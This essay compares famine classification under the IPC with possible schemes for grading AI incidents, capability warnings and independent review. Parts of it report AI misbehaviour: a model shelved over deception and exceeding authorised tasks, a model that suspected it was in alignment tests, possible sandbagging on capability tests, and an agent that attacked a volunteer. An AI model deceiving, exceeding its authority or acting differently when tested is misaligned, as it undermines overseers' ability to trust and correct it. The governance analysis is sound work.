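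Some calculations need only the order of the levels, such as the share of incidents at level 4 or worse. The IPC's 20 percent rule is another example. It ranks people from best off to worst off and gives the area the phase of the person who is worse off than 80 percent of the others. If the IPC renumbered its phases 1, 2, 10, 50 and 1,000, every area would keep the same classification. An AI scale could also compare kinds of harm by order alone. If one kind has a larger share of incidents than another at level 2 or worse, at level 3 or worse, and so on up to the top, it is worse however far apart the levels are. In the invented sets above, A has more incidents at level 3 or worse and B has more at level 5, so the order doesn't settle which is worse, and someone has to decide openly how much a level 5 incident matters.

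### The ricin plot with two labels

In the stress test by Gomez and colleagues, the assessors discarded the alleged ricin plot in India because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. The accused already knew some toxicology, so a chatbot might have added little even if they had used one.

The framework asks how confident the assessor is about the cause. Gomez and colleagues considered making confidence a separate criterion, but included it in the causation question because that was simpler to operate. As a result, the outcome doesn't record how confident the assessor was. "Discard" is the outcome for the ricin plot, where nobody knew whether AI was a cause, the school shooting, where it probably was not, and the Israeli targeting systems, where causation was not the issue.

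IPC analysts would have treated the ricin plot more like an area shaded grey on their maps. The record below illustrates how an AI scale could do the same.

| Field | Entry for the ricin plot (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Harm that occurred | level 1, because police stopped the plot |
| Harm that could have followed | level 3 or 4, depending on how the poison was used |
| Evidence for a role for AI | R0, unconfirmed |
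| Evidence against | the accused already knew some toxicology |
| Classification | role of AI undetermined |
| Next step | ask police and chatbot developers for records, and review in 30 days |

This record would rightly not have escalated the case. The IPC's ordinary rules don't allow a classification based on R0 evidence, so "AI incident with reasonable evidence" would have been too strong a label. But someone would have had to request the records that could have settled the question.

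Keeping every doubtful case open would take a lot of work, because police could find a chatbot on almost any suspect's phone. It would be sensible to keep a case open only if the possible harm is at level 4 or above, or if the case involves a danger that leads straight to escalation. Minor cases with no evidence of a role for AI could still be closed.

*AI Harmonics* cites research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the severity of the same incident differently because information is missing. The MIT tracker handles this better, at least in its raw data. According to Giudici and colleagues, its export includes a confidence field and notes on missing information, and it rates direct, indirect and inferred harms separately. For financial harm, the inferred ratings average about 1.7 and the direct ratings about 1.3, on the calculation above. A chart that mixed the two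 would make the less well-supported harms look worse than the reported ones.

A reliability score for AI evidence could also keep the IPC's two tests of method and timeliness. The equivalent of the current season would be the current version of the model, since a test of today's chatbot may reveal little about what last year's told a user. Again as an illustration:

| Score | What might earn it |
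|---|---|
| R2 | complete logs from the version involved, examined by someone independent of the developer |
| R1 | the developer's own summary of those logs, or outside tests of a different version |
| R0 | a news report, an allegation in a lawsuit, or a screenshot with no record behind it |

The independence of the source matters more for AI incidents than in the IPC's scores, which don't depend on who collected the data. The IPC can rely on rival agencies to question a survey. A company's summary of its own logs might cover the right model and period but omit the worst conversation.

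### Developers hold most of the evidence

Gomez and colleagues call the underlying problem "detection asymmetry". The developer can see that a user asked for help with a poison but not what the user did afterwards. A hospital or police force can see the victim but not the conversation, so neither it nor the developer can grade the whole incident alone.

The cases vary in how much of the evidence the developer held. Anthropic detected and disrupted the spying campaign that used Claude Code, so most of what outsiders know about the AI's role probably comes from the company. In the school shooting case, the flagged conversations were in OpenAI's internal systems. An AI coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code, but nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it.

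Outsiders did better when they could examine a system themselves. Security researchers got into Moltbook's exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The ratings company NewsGuard questioned ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the Russian propaganda network's claims 33 percent of the time. Anyone who can use a chatbot can run such an audit, which would score well for method.

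Gomez and colleagues think developers could close part of the gap by pooling data with users' identities removed. But they point out that this would not have uncovered the Russian campaign, which left little trace in developers' data.

Assessors may be unable to see a developer's private records, just as IPC analysts may be unable to enter a district behind a front line, so an AI scale could borrow the IPC's approach. Assessors would ask the developer for its records and set a deadline. If the records didn't arrive, assessors would grade the incident on outside evidence and print "developer records not supplied" beside the grade. The developer could no longer get a case discarded by withholding its records, and could improve the evidence only by handing them over.

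The method would work less well for AI incidents than it does for hunger. Graves and thin children are visible outside the area that surveyors can't enter, and they are signs of the famine itself. Outside tests can show that a chatbot is able to help someone make ricin, but the assessor needs the conversation to determine whether it helped the people in this case.

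## Warnings issued before the harm

An IPC report normally has two maps, one showing current conditions and one showing what analysts expect over the next few months. Donors can act on the second map before conditions get worse. AI developers also try to act before harm occurs, by testing new models for dangerous abilities.

### How analysts project a phase

Analysts first classify present conditions, then write down what they assume will change, such as rain, prices, fighting and aid. In an example from the IPC manual, 32 percent of households already scored high on a measure of how much they were stretching their food. Poor households usually got about 55 percent of their year's food from maize they grew. Forecasters expected weak rains in October and November, which would reduce harvests and farm wages. Families would then run out of stored food and have to buy it, and the share of households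 with high scores would rise.

A projection describes the most likely scenario. Analysts include the effect of planned food aid that donors will probably fund and deliver, considering whether conflict, corruption or lack of access might stop it. Then they apply the 20 percent rule as usual. They also list risk factors to watch, such as flash floods or renewed fighting, which should prompt an update if they change. An update can use four new pieces of evidence on contributing factors, rated R1 or better, instead of a new hunger survey, as long as the original evidence will be no more than 12 months old when the projection period ends.

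Projections also have star ratings. A three-star projection needs a three-star classification of the current situation plus six pieces of evidence about future trends. The stars don't measure how likely the forecast is to come true.

Analysts can project a famine in an area that is still below the famine cut-offs if they conclude that it will pass them. The IPC's standard wording is that famine will occur if conditions evolve as expected and aid is "insufficient to prevent it". The condition about aid is confusing because analysts should already have counted the aid they expect in the projection.

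### Risk of Famine

When analysts consider famine plausible but not the most likely outcome, they issue a separate statement called a risk of Famine. FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2025) explains when its analysts do this.

| How likely is a scenario that leads to famine? | What FEWS NET does |
|---|---|
| Very low or low | makes no statement |
| Moderate | announces a risk of Famine |
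| High or very high | classifies the area as Famine or Famine Likely for the projection period |

FEWS NET gives no percentages for these words. Its analysts judge the likelihood from reports on the ground, forecasts and past trends. Severe drought is always possible in the Horn of Africa, for example, so a permanent warning there would be uninformative. FEWS NET announces a risk there only in years when severe drought is moderately likely and would probably lead to famine. The statement lasts up to eight months, and analysts reassess it at least every four.

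The IPC (2024) stresses in a fact sheet that a risk of Famine is not a classification and that analysts should not attach a population estimate to it. The numbers of people in each phase in an IPC report refer to the most likely scenario.

### Baidoa in 2026

Baidoa, a city in southwest Somalia, shelters hundreds of thousands of people who have fled conflict and hunger. In April 2026, drought threatened the surrounding region. FEWS NET's *Bay Bakool agropastoral areas face risk of Famine if gu rains underperform* (2026) concerned the April to June rains. Those rains came late and were below average, according to a regional statement by the FSNWG (2026), a food security working group for East Africa. The statement gave a projection of 6 million Somalis in Crisis or worse, over half a million more than the previous projection.

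By June the worst case had changed from too little rain to too much. FEWS NET (2026) expected flooding from October like that of 2023, mostly in places that often flood. But it saw a credible risk of flooding as severe and widespread as in 1997 or 2019, which would destroy crops, cut people off from markets and aid, and probably cause famine. The areas at risk included settlements of displaced people in Baidoa. The FAO (2026) quoted a forecast that El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that can bring heavy rain to East Africa, was more than 90 percent likely. Extreme floods were less likely than El Niño itself, and famine depended on the floods.

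The IPC published its own warning on 23 September. IPC's *Somalia* (2026) contained two findings about Baidoa's displaced people for October to December:

- In the most likely scenario, nearly 26,000 of them would be in Catastrophe.
- In a plausible worst case, with more severe flooding and displacement, they would face a risk of Famine.

Reuters' *Thousands of displaced in southwest Somalia could be in famine by year-end* (2026) gives the 26,000 as 5 percent of the displaced population, which implies a total of about 520,000. For famine, at least 20 percent would have to be in Catastrophe, or about 104,000 people. The headline links "thousands" to the possible famine, but that number came from the scenario without one.

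In November the analysts updated their assessment with data collected since August on food, malnutrition, deaths and displacement. IPC's *Somalia* (2026) kept Baidoa's displaced people in Phase 4, Emergency, and dropped the risk of Famine because the severe flooding had not happened. The national figure for people in Crisis or worse in October to December fell from 5.4 million to 5.3 million. allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026), which reprints a UN News story, quotes the IPC's view that the worst case was "unlikely to occur before the end of 2026". The IPC's update didn't cover January, the last month of FEWS NET's June warning.

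The September warning was not an error. The IPC had said that extreme flooding was plausible, and plausible events often don't happen. There was no famine because the floods didn't come. Aid doesn't seem to explain it, since Reuters reported that food aid would reach only 70,400 people a month across Somalia, or 1.3 percent of those in need.

A single case can't show whether analysts warn of such risks too often. That would take a long list of past warnings, and the existing one is short and inconsistent. World Peace Foundation's *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (2025) records a risk of Famine in Unity, South Sudan, in February 2016. Famine occurred in two of its counties a year later, past the eight months that FEWS NET now allows. The table also lists a risk of Famine in Somalia in April and November 2022, but the IPC counts Somalia in 2022 among its famine projections. Anyone scoring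 these warnings would have to decide whether each was a projection or a risk, because only a projection counts as an error if famine doesn't follow.

### How often projections come true

Researchers usually test a projection by comparing it with the classification analysts later give the same area. Backer and Billing (2021), in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*, did this for FEWS NET in 25 countries from 2009 to 2020. The projections were right 84 percent of the time. Accuracy fell sharply as hunger became more severe, and most errors overestimated its severity.

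High overall accuracy is easier to reach than it looks, because many areas stay in Phase 1 or 2 from one season to the next, so always predicting "no change" would often be right. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security* (2024) therefore compared FEWS NET's projections with simple rules, which is a fairer test. According to *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation found that accuracy in Somalia was among the lowest of any country FEWS NET covers.

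Seyffer and colleagues tested both systems in Somalia, district by district, from 2017 to 2025.

| Compared with the later classification | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Projected phase was right | 61.8 percent | 64.5 percent |
| Projected phase was too high | 26.6 percent | 22.0 percent |
| Projected phase was too low | 11.6 percent | 13.6 percent |

Nearly all the wrong projections missed by only one phase. But for Phases 3 and 4, where the decision to send aid matters most, both systems were right less than half the time. An area projected to be in Emergency (Phase 4) was more likely to end up in a lower phase than to reach Emergency. There were too few Phase 5 cases to judge.

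These figures don't show that the IPC forecasts better than FEWS NET. The FEWS NET projections in the study covered periods four to eight months ahead and the IPC's one to six, so FEWS NET had the harder task. The IPC's score is also based on only 12 pairs of projection and later classification, against 24 for FEWS NET. The IPC data had a gap from June 2021 to July 2022, during the long drought of 2021 to 2023, so the study left out some of the most important projections.

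The later classification is also an imperfect check on the warning, because the same organisations produce both. A team that misjudged hunger in one direction in March could make the same error in July.

### When a warning prevents what it predicted

Suppose ten districts are heading for famine and analysts warn about all ten. Donors respond in six and prevent it. A study that compares projections with outcomes would find the analysts right in four cases out of ten, but it would have found them right in all ten if the donors had ignored every warning.

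Seyffer and colleagues cite a study by Hillbruner and Moloney, which found that FEWS NET gave timely and accurate warnings before the 2011 famine in Somalia, but decision-makers did not act on them. The warnings were a success by the usual measure, but about 250,000 people died in the famine.

The IPC's Famine Review Committee, the independent experts who check famine findings, objects to scoring warnings this way. Its *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) argues that projections exist to prompt action, so a projection should count as "effective, rather than inaccurate" if that action prevents the harm. Critics of the IPC count the same projection as an error, and so does any study that only compares projected phases with actual ones.

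The committee's argument is sound where the warning caused the action. But if analysts could use it every time a projection failed, nobody could ever show that they had been wrong. Backer and Billing partly support the argument, because the pattern of errors appeared to be connected to differences in humanitarian response, as well as to climate and conflict. Seyffer and colleagues found the largest errors towards the end of major droughts or just after them, and suspect that analysts overestimated how long the damage would last. They didn't test whether aid explained those errors.

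The IPC's written assumptions offer a way to tell the cases apart. The table below is an illustration, not an IPC procedure.

| What happened to the assumptions | The projected harm occurred | The harm did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| They held | the projection was right | the projection was wrong |
| Somebody did more than the projection assumed | the response was too small or too late | the response probably prevented it |
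| Something else changed, such as the weather | the analysts may have been right by luck | the forecast was wrong about that factor |

Since a projection already includes expected aid, only aid beyond that amount could count as a response to the warning. An evaluator would need to know how much aid was planned, how much arrived and when. Comparing similar districts that did and didn't get the extra aid would be better. However, donors tend to send it where things are worst, which makes it look less useful than it was.

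### The cycle in Gaza

The IPC Famine Review Committee saw the same sequence several times in Gaza. Restrictions on supplies led to more hunger, disease and malnutrition. The IPC issued an alert or a new analysis, and more supplies were usually allowed in. Malnutrition then eased a little, moving away from the famine cut-offs. A few months later supplies fell again, malnutrition rose and the IPC issued another warning. The last alert before the famine analysis of August 2025 came on 29 July, and supplies began to increase in early August, as the committee started its review.

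The repeated sequence is more convincing than a single warning followed by a single improvement, but it doesn't prove that the alerts caused the extra supplies. For example, the ceasefire that began on 19 January 2025 could have raised supplies regardless of what the IPC published.

The committee notes that its projections for Gaza depended mainly on the intensity of the fighting and the volume of supplies, and that the warring parties controlled both. Unlike a drought, those parties could respond to a forecast. Each round of relief could also end once the danger was out of the news, while most people were still very hungry. A party that wanted to avoid a famine classification would only have to keep conditions just short of famine.

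AI developers are in a similar position, since a company warned about its model can change the model, restrict it or do nothing. Unlike the parties in Gaza, the company usually also writes the warning.

### What capability thresholds measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that lists dangerous abilities and what the company will do if a model acquires them. The table describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as revised in February 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The companies revise these documents often.

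| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered | help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and early work on models that could evade control |
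| Who tests | its own staff, with outside review of some risk reports | its own staff, with outside experts for some tests | its own staff, with outside testers for some models |
| Who decides | the chief executive and a designated officer | company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | internal governance bodies |
| What crossing a threshold requires | stronger protection against misuse and theft, and a published account of the risk | safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development too at "Critical" | tighter security for the model's weights, and a reviewed safety case before release |

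The biological thresholds are the easiest to compare. OpenAI's "High" level applies if a model gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Anthropic's threshold is similar. Google DeepMind asks whether the model would add to the expected harm in specified scenarios, which is closer to a forecast. No outside body checks whether a model that crosses one company's threshold would also cross another's.

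Google DeepMind's framework also sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level, to warn that a model could reach that level before the next round of tests. These thresholds are the closest equivalent to an IPC projection in the three policies, because they allow for change between tests.

Anthropic also acted on incomplete evidence in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for them. The IPC's label "Famine with reasonable evidence" works in much the same way.

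The IPC has no scale for abilities. The closest match is its contributing factors, such as a failed harvest or a closed road, which help explain and forecast hunger. Analysts don't project a phase from a drought forecast alone, because they also need to know how people are eating now and what they have left to sell. A capability threshold is more like a drought index, which measures the hazard but not the people exposed to it.

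Aid agencies sometimes combine a forecast of the hazard with a projection of its effects. Seyffer and colleagues describe a drought plan for Somalia, approved in 2024 by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, that releases help only when a drought forecast and projected food insecurity both pass set limits. For AI, the first condition would cover what the model can do, and the second would cover who can use it and what stops them from misusing it. Requiring both conditions would be a mistake for the most dangerous abilities, because a developer that trusted its safeguards could then ignore the first.

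A capability warning could borrow the IPC's written assumptions instead. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Ability | can guide a novice through most of the steps in making a known pathogen |
| Evidence | R1: the developer's account of its own tests |
| Valid for | six months, or until the next version of the model |
| Assumptions | people can use it only through the company's service, the filters work, nobody steals the weights |
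| Most likely scenario | no serious harm |
| Plausible worst case | somebody steals the weights, and a release of the pathogen kills many people |
| Watch for | attempted break-ins, new ways round the filters, a freely downloadable model with the same ability |

A reader could then see what the developer was relying on. If someone bypassed the filters in the second month, the developer would have to rewrite the warning even though the model's ability had not changed.

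### When the test itself is in doubt

A warning before release can lead a company to withhold a model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelling its planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

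Those tests examined what the model tended to do, not what it was able to do. A capable model that reliably refuses to deceive is less worrying than a weaker one that doesn't, so an AI warning scale would need to record both ability and tendency.

Like a famine warning that works, the decision is also hard to evaluate, because nobody will find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if the public had used it. OpenAI can keep testing the model, which nobody can do with a famine that didn't happen, but outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish.

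A test is less useful if the model recognises it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This doesn't prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, but testers can't easily rule that out. Help Net Security reported in November that Anthropic thinks such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a test of ability, the danger would be that the model deliberately did badly. A test that the model probably recognised should not earn an R2 on the reliability scale suggested earlier for AI evidence, however careful the testers were.

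On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give it a passage and record the probability it assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. For *N* pieces with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

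perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*)

If a model gave the right answer a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, its perplexity over the two would be 4, the same as if it had guessed at random among four options each time. Lower perplexity is better.

Unlike the capability thresholds, perplexity is a single number that every company can calculate on the same text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures four days later and offered to collaborate. But he argued in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make a model much better at, say, breaking into computers without making it better at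 predicting text. A company could use it to keep improving its model while staying under a perplexity limit.

Kaplan's objection is strong if perplexity alone decides when a company must show its safeguards. IPC analysts use a comparable measure, rainfall, which is easy to measure and available early. They use it to forecast hunger but don't classify an area on rainfall alone. Perplexity could likewise be an early sign that a new model needs closer testing, while tests of particular abilities determine what the company must do.

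### Triggers that need no harm

A developer can withhold an unreleased model, but once a dangerous model is in use, or somebody has stolen its weights, there may be no time to weigh the evidence. The World Health Organization requires countries to report even one case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of influenza that spreads between people, and a similar rule would fit such situations.

Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify a similar rule for AI:

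- The time in which anyone could still intervene is short.
- Without action, severe and irreversible harm is likely.
- Nobody can see both the route to the harm and the harm itself.

The theft of a dangerous model's weights meets all three. The thief can copy the file within hours, the company can't get it back, and any attack would happen where the company can't see it. Most existing legal triggers, including the EU and California ones described earlier, would still not apply until somebody was hurt.

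When a company discovers a dangerous ability in its own laboratory, it can still delay the release, so the time for action isn't short. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that safety tests may find such risks before release, but they raise the question of escalation when someone observes the danger in actual use. GPT-6.1 Astra would not have met their conditions, and OpenAI didn't need an international response to shelve it. A regulator might still want to know about such a result, but a routine notice would be enough.

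A laboratory can confirm smallpox with a test that another laboratory can repeat, so a government has little room to argue about whether the WHO's rule applies. An AI rule will be hard to make as clear, because "expert-level help" with a weapon is a judgement, and two assessors reading the same conversation could disagree. The WHO's rule also requires some harm, since a case of smallpox is a sick person, but it applies regardless of the number of cases. An AI trigger based on the theft of a model would have to apply earlier, before anyone was harmed.

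The list of events that trigger a warning should be short and include only events that investigators can confirm quickly. Stolen weights are a good candidate because they can often establish that a file was copied to an outside system. Loss of control is harder to confirm. A broader list would catch more real dangers but also produce more false alarms, and governments that had responded to several false alarms might be slow to respond to the next warning.

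## Who classifies, who reviews and who declares

Before a phase becomes public, analysts inside the country agree on a classification, a support office at the FAO in Rome can check how they reached it, and a committee of outside experts must review any finding of famine. Governments or UN leaders then decide whether to declare a famine. In AI, the developer usually does the testing, grading and reporting, and no outside body has to agree.

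### The working group

A national technical working group plans and leads each analysis. Its members are technical staff from ministries, UN agencies, charities and research bodies. Under the IPC manual, the government hosts the group and supplies the chair where feasible, but a co-chair must come from another organisation in the global partnership. South Sudan's group had 19 members in 2020, five of them government bodies, and the agriculture ministry co-chaired it with the World Food Programme.

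These members have different stakes in the result. A ministry may want a lower phase than the evidence supports, and an agency that raises money for food aid may want a higher one, so each has a reason to check how the other interprets a survey. The IPC also expects agencies to act more readily on a finding they helped reach.

An organisation can classify an area without the group, which the IPC calls an IPC-compatible analysis. FEWS NET works this way, and gives timing, urgency and the need for independence as possible reasons to do so. The organisation must state that its result doesn't rest on consensus, and it can't skip the famine review. In May 2024 the Famine Review Committee examined FEWS NET's analysis of northern Gaza and did not find it plausible.

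### The support unit and its checks

The Global Support Unit in Rome trains analysts, sends facilitators to difficult analyses and publishes the results. It answers to a steering committee of senior officers from the partner organisations. The UK, the EU and the United States were the main funders in 2021. All three also give food aid, so they use the analysis they fund to decide where to send help.

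Every analysis ends with a self-assessment, in which the team goes through the IPC's 13 protocols and records any that it did not follow. The unit can then order an external quality review in three situations:

- The team can't agree whether an area is in Phase 4 or 5.
- The team classified a place that surveyors could not reach, without the unit's help.
- The self-assessment, or a complaint from someone who took part, suggests that the team broke the rules.

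Any member of the analysis team can write to the unit directly. Reviewers come from the unit and, where possible, partner organisations, and cannot have worked on the analysis. They have three to five days to review the worksheets remotely before the results come out.

### The Famine Review Committee

A finding of Famine, on solid or on reasonable evidence, always goes to the Famine Review Committee. The working group doesn't have to agree that there is a famine for a review to start. According to an IPC fact sheet, there are four ways to start one:

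- The working group concludes that at least one area is in Famine.
- The group can't agree on whether there is a famine.
- The support unit is worried about famine conditions.
- One of the IPC's global partners officially asks for a review.

The last two matter most when a government controls the working group, because an outsider can start a review without the group's consent. A team of experts from the partner organisations first screens the analysis and identifies the difficult points. The committee then decides whether the classification is plausible. FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024) gives two to three weeks as the usual length of the whole process. A 2022 review for Somalia took nearly four weeks, from 5 August to 1 September, according to Feinstein International Center's *Dan Maxwell and Famine Review Committee Activated on Somalia* (2022).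 The committee agreed with the working group's projection of famine around Baidoa from October to December that year.

Four to six specialists in food security, nutrition and health lead each review, on terms described in the IPC's *Call for expressions of interest*. Members may not belong to any of the IPC's technical or governing bodies, and they don't represent their employers. They deal only with the head of the support unit, who passes messages to everyone else. There are one to six reviews a year, each taking 60 to 80 hours, and the IPC intends to pay for the work. It prefers applicants who would make the committee more diverse in nationality, gender, language and other respects.

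The committee is more independent of the country analysis than of the IPC itself. Of the five members who reviewed South Sudan in 2020, Nicholas Haan wrote the first IPC manual, and the 2021 manual thanks two others, Oleg Bilukha and Andrew Seal. They were well qualified to judge whether an analysis followed the rules, but a critic who thinks a cut-off is wrong would need a different reviewer. According to NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza*, four of the five also sat on a later review of Gaza, which drew attacks on the committee's neutrality. The article argues for naming the people who make these decisions, because doing so leaves a record that others can trace.

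### Publishing and declaring

The working group should release its results within 15 days of finishing the analysis. If it needs longer, the IPC's website should carry preliminary findings within 21 days, with a note that the official release is pending. Both limits are preferences, but the second means a government can't keep a result secret just by never holding a press conference. The committee's report also goes on the website, beside the country report.

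The IPC's only sanction is the loss of its logo. The working group may put the logo on a report only if it followed all 13 protocols, and the steering committee can order it to take the logo off. This works because donors rely on the IPC, but a government that doesn't need donors to believe its figures can publish without the logo.

Declaring a famine is separate from classifying one. Governments and international agencies formally state that a famine exists, while the IPC "just sets the evidence", according to Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?*. Even specialists blur the terms. FEWS NET's guide to the review process, for example, uses "declared" for the classification itself.

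Separating classification from declaration protects the finding from officials who might not want to announce it. A president who refuses to say "famine" doesn't change the classification, and analysts don't have to consider whether the word would embarrass an ally or help raise money. The separation also lets politicians delay by accepting the classification without declaring a famine, which leaves the public unsure whether there "officially" is one.

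### South Sudan in 2020

An analysis in South Sudan tested most of these rules at once. Buchanan-Smith, Cocking and Sharp (2021) reconstructed it in *Independent Review of the IPC South Sudan* from more than 70 interviews and recordings of the meetings. More than 100 people took part, online because of the pandemic. After three weeks they had agreed on 73 counties, but not on how many people were in Catastrophe in the other six.

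| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | the national workshop began |
| 17 November | the working group's chair asked for a quality review |
| 19 November | the reviewers found indicators above famine levels in Pibor, which brought in the Famine Review Committee |
| 2 December | the support unit presented both sets of findings to the working group |
| 11 December | the support unit published both reports |
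| 12 December | the agriculture ministry denounced their release without government consent |
| 18 December | the government released its own analysis, which most of the working group had not endorsed |
| 22 December | the support unit published a second analysis that used the reviewers' findings for the six counties |

The government's version put 24,000 people in Catastrophe, about a quarter of the 92,000 mentioned earlier, and its map showed no area in Phase 5. The other map showed the famine in western Pibor. Both maps looked official, and they differed only in the counties where people were worst off.

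The review process served its purpose, because the finding was published despite the government's objection. But the rules didn't make clear who had the final say. The working group can adjust its final analysis after seeing the committee's report, and the manual doesn't specify what happens if the group rejects that report. The steering committee had to decide while the two sides were already publishing.

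Buchanan-Smith and colleagues traced the breakdown partly to mixed roles. The support unit was in charge of quality control, but its regional coordinator had also facilitated the workshop and its head chaired the famine review. They recommended separating chairing, facilitation and quality assurance, and creating a confidential way for participants to raise concerns. They also wanted everyone to agree on a review's timetable and possible outcomes before it started.

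### What the design costs

The process is slow. It took 57 days to get from the first day of the workshop to the second published map, with new data arriving along the way. In a district of 100,000 people with a death rate at the famine cut-off, about 420 would die during a three-week review. Agencies can act before the result because Phase 4 already warrants urgent action, but a donor who is waiting for a famine classification won't act until the review ends.

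The IPC also depends on host governments because it aims for each country to own and lead the process, while keeping the analysis independent. Buchanan-Smith and colleagues call it a fundamental design flaw that the model breaks down when these two aims conflict. They list earlier problems in South Sudan, including a 2016 analysis that the government didn't endorse and a 2018 analysis that it didn't release. Without governments, the IPC would lose local staff, statistics and permission to travel, so the co-chair and the outside reviews are a compromise.

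Consensus can hide disagreement. Suppose half a team thinks 24 percent of a district's people are in Catastrophe, the other half thinks 12 percent, and they settle on 18. That is below the 20 percent needed for famine, so the district stays in Emergency. Because nobody has reported a breakdown in consensus, no review starts automatically. A partner could still ask for one, but it would have to dispute a figure it had just accepted. Earlier evaluations summarised by Buchanan-Smith and colleagues found that political compromise sometimes affected the results.

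The *Global Report on Food Crises*, which draws on IPC results, handles disagreement better. Its publisher, the Food Security Information Network (FSIN), says in its *Technical notes* (2024) that the report carries a disclaimer where its partners disagree about how many people are hungry or how badly. Readers can then see that a figure is disputed without having to find the minutes.

### Who fills these roles for AI

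An AI developer, like a host government in a food crisis, controls access to the evidence, knows the situation best and has a reason to prefer a lower grade. The IPC lets the host government take part in the classification, and often chair it, but also lets others start a review and publish the findings. A developer usually faces neither check, so an authority that receives only the reports developers choose to send can't count the cases they don't report.

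Several bodies could take over parts of the work. The suggestions in the third column are illustrations, and none of these bodies has agreed to them.

| IPC role | Who fills it for hunger | Who could fill it for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | the working group | the developer, with a government AI security institute and private evaluators | a right for the outsiders to take part |
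| Support and check | the Global Support Unit | the EU AI Office | a common scale to check against |
| Review the worst cases | the Famine Review Committee | a panel drawn from institutes, evaluators and universities | the panel |
| Start a review | the working group, the support unit or any global partner | regulators, security institutes, a developer's own staff | a rule that a review must follow |
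| Publish the result | the support unit | the EU AI Office, or California's Office of Emergency Services | a deadline for publishing findings on a single case |
| Declare | governments and UN leaders | governments | an agreed finding to declare |

The EU AI Office comes closest to having a full set of powers. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. Article 90 also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a concrete risk across the EU. This almost lets another party start a review, but the office decides whether to act on the alert, and the alert concerns the risk a model poses rather than how a developer graded a particular incident.

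California's Office of Emergency Services mainly collects reports of critical safety incidents, which both developers and members of the public can submit. The law requires it to publish an anonymised summary each year, but not to investigate reports or correct developers' accounts. The office could take on the support unit's job of calling in reviewers, but it would need a new legal power and technical staff.

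AI security institutes have the staff to help with reviews. The UK's institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and its experts could sit on a review panel or prepare cases for one. However, its access to unreleased models depends largely on developers' cooperation, and a government that wants a strong AI industry at home has its own interest in how incidents are graded. Private evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, are more like the charities in a working group. They add a second opinion, but they also need developers to give them access, and some earn fees from the companies whose models they test. An evaluator that worked on a model should not review decisions about it, just as IPC reviewers must not have taken part in the analysis they review.

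### A review that someone else can start

The IPC rule that a partner can ask for a review, whatever the working group has concluded, is more useful for AI than the IPC's mandatory review, which would not help much on its own. The mandatory review starts when analysts say "famine", so it mainly guards against using the word too easily. A developer is more likely to make the opposite mistake, by grading an incident too low or wrongly concluding that a model hasn't reached a capability threshold. If a review followed only when a developer admitted a serious incident, the candid developers would get all the scrutiny.

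As an illustration, an AI rule might look like this:

| Question | Possible rule (illustration) |
|---|---|
| When is a review automatic? | a developer grades an incident at level 4 or 5, or finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold |
| Who else can start one? | a regulator, a security institute, or two outside evaluators acting together |
| What can a developer's staff do? | raise a concern in confidence with the body that convenes reviews |
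| Who sits on it? | five named experts with no recent income from the developer |
| How long does it take? | 21 days |
| What comes out? | a public grade, the developer's reply and any dissent, without trade secrets or dangerous details |

The workload would be manageable if the panel took few cases. If it reviewed one in a hundred of the roughly 3,000 cases that the OECD's monitor finds each year, and each of five members spent 70 hours on every review, the total would be 10,500 hours, or about six people working full time. Choosing which cases to review would be harder, and rivals or campaigners might request reviews to embarrass a company. Requiring two evaluators to act together would prevent some of these requests, but it could also stop a lone evaluator who is right.

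Three weeks is too long to wait when somebody has stolen a model's weights. The developer should then alert governments at once, under a rule like the one for smallpox, and the panel should review the grade afterwards. If the panel found the alarm unjustified, it could say so publicly, which would also give governments a record of how often such alarms are wrong.

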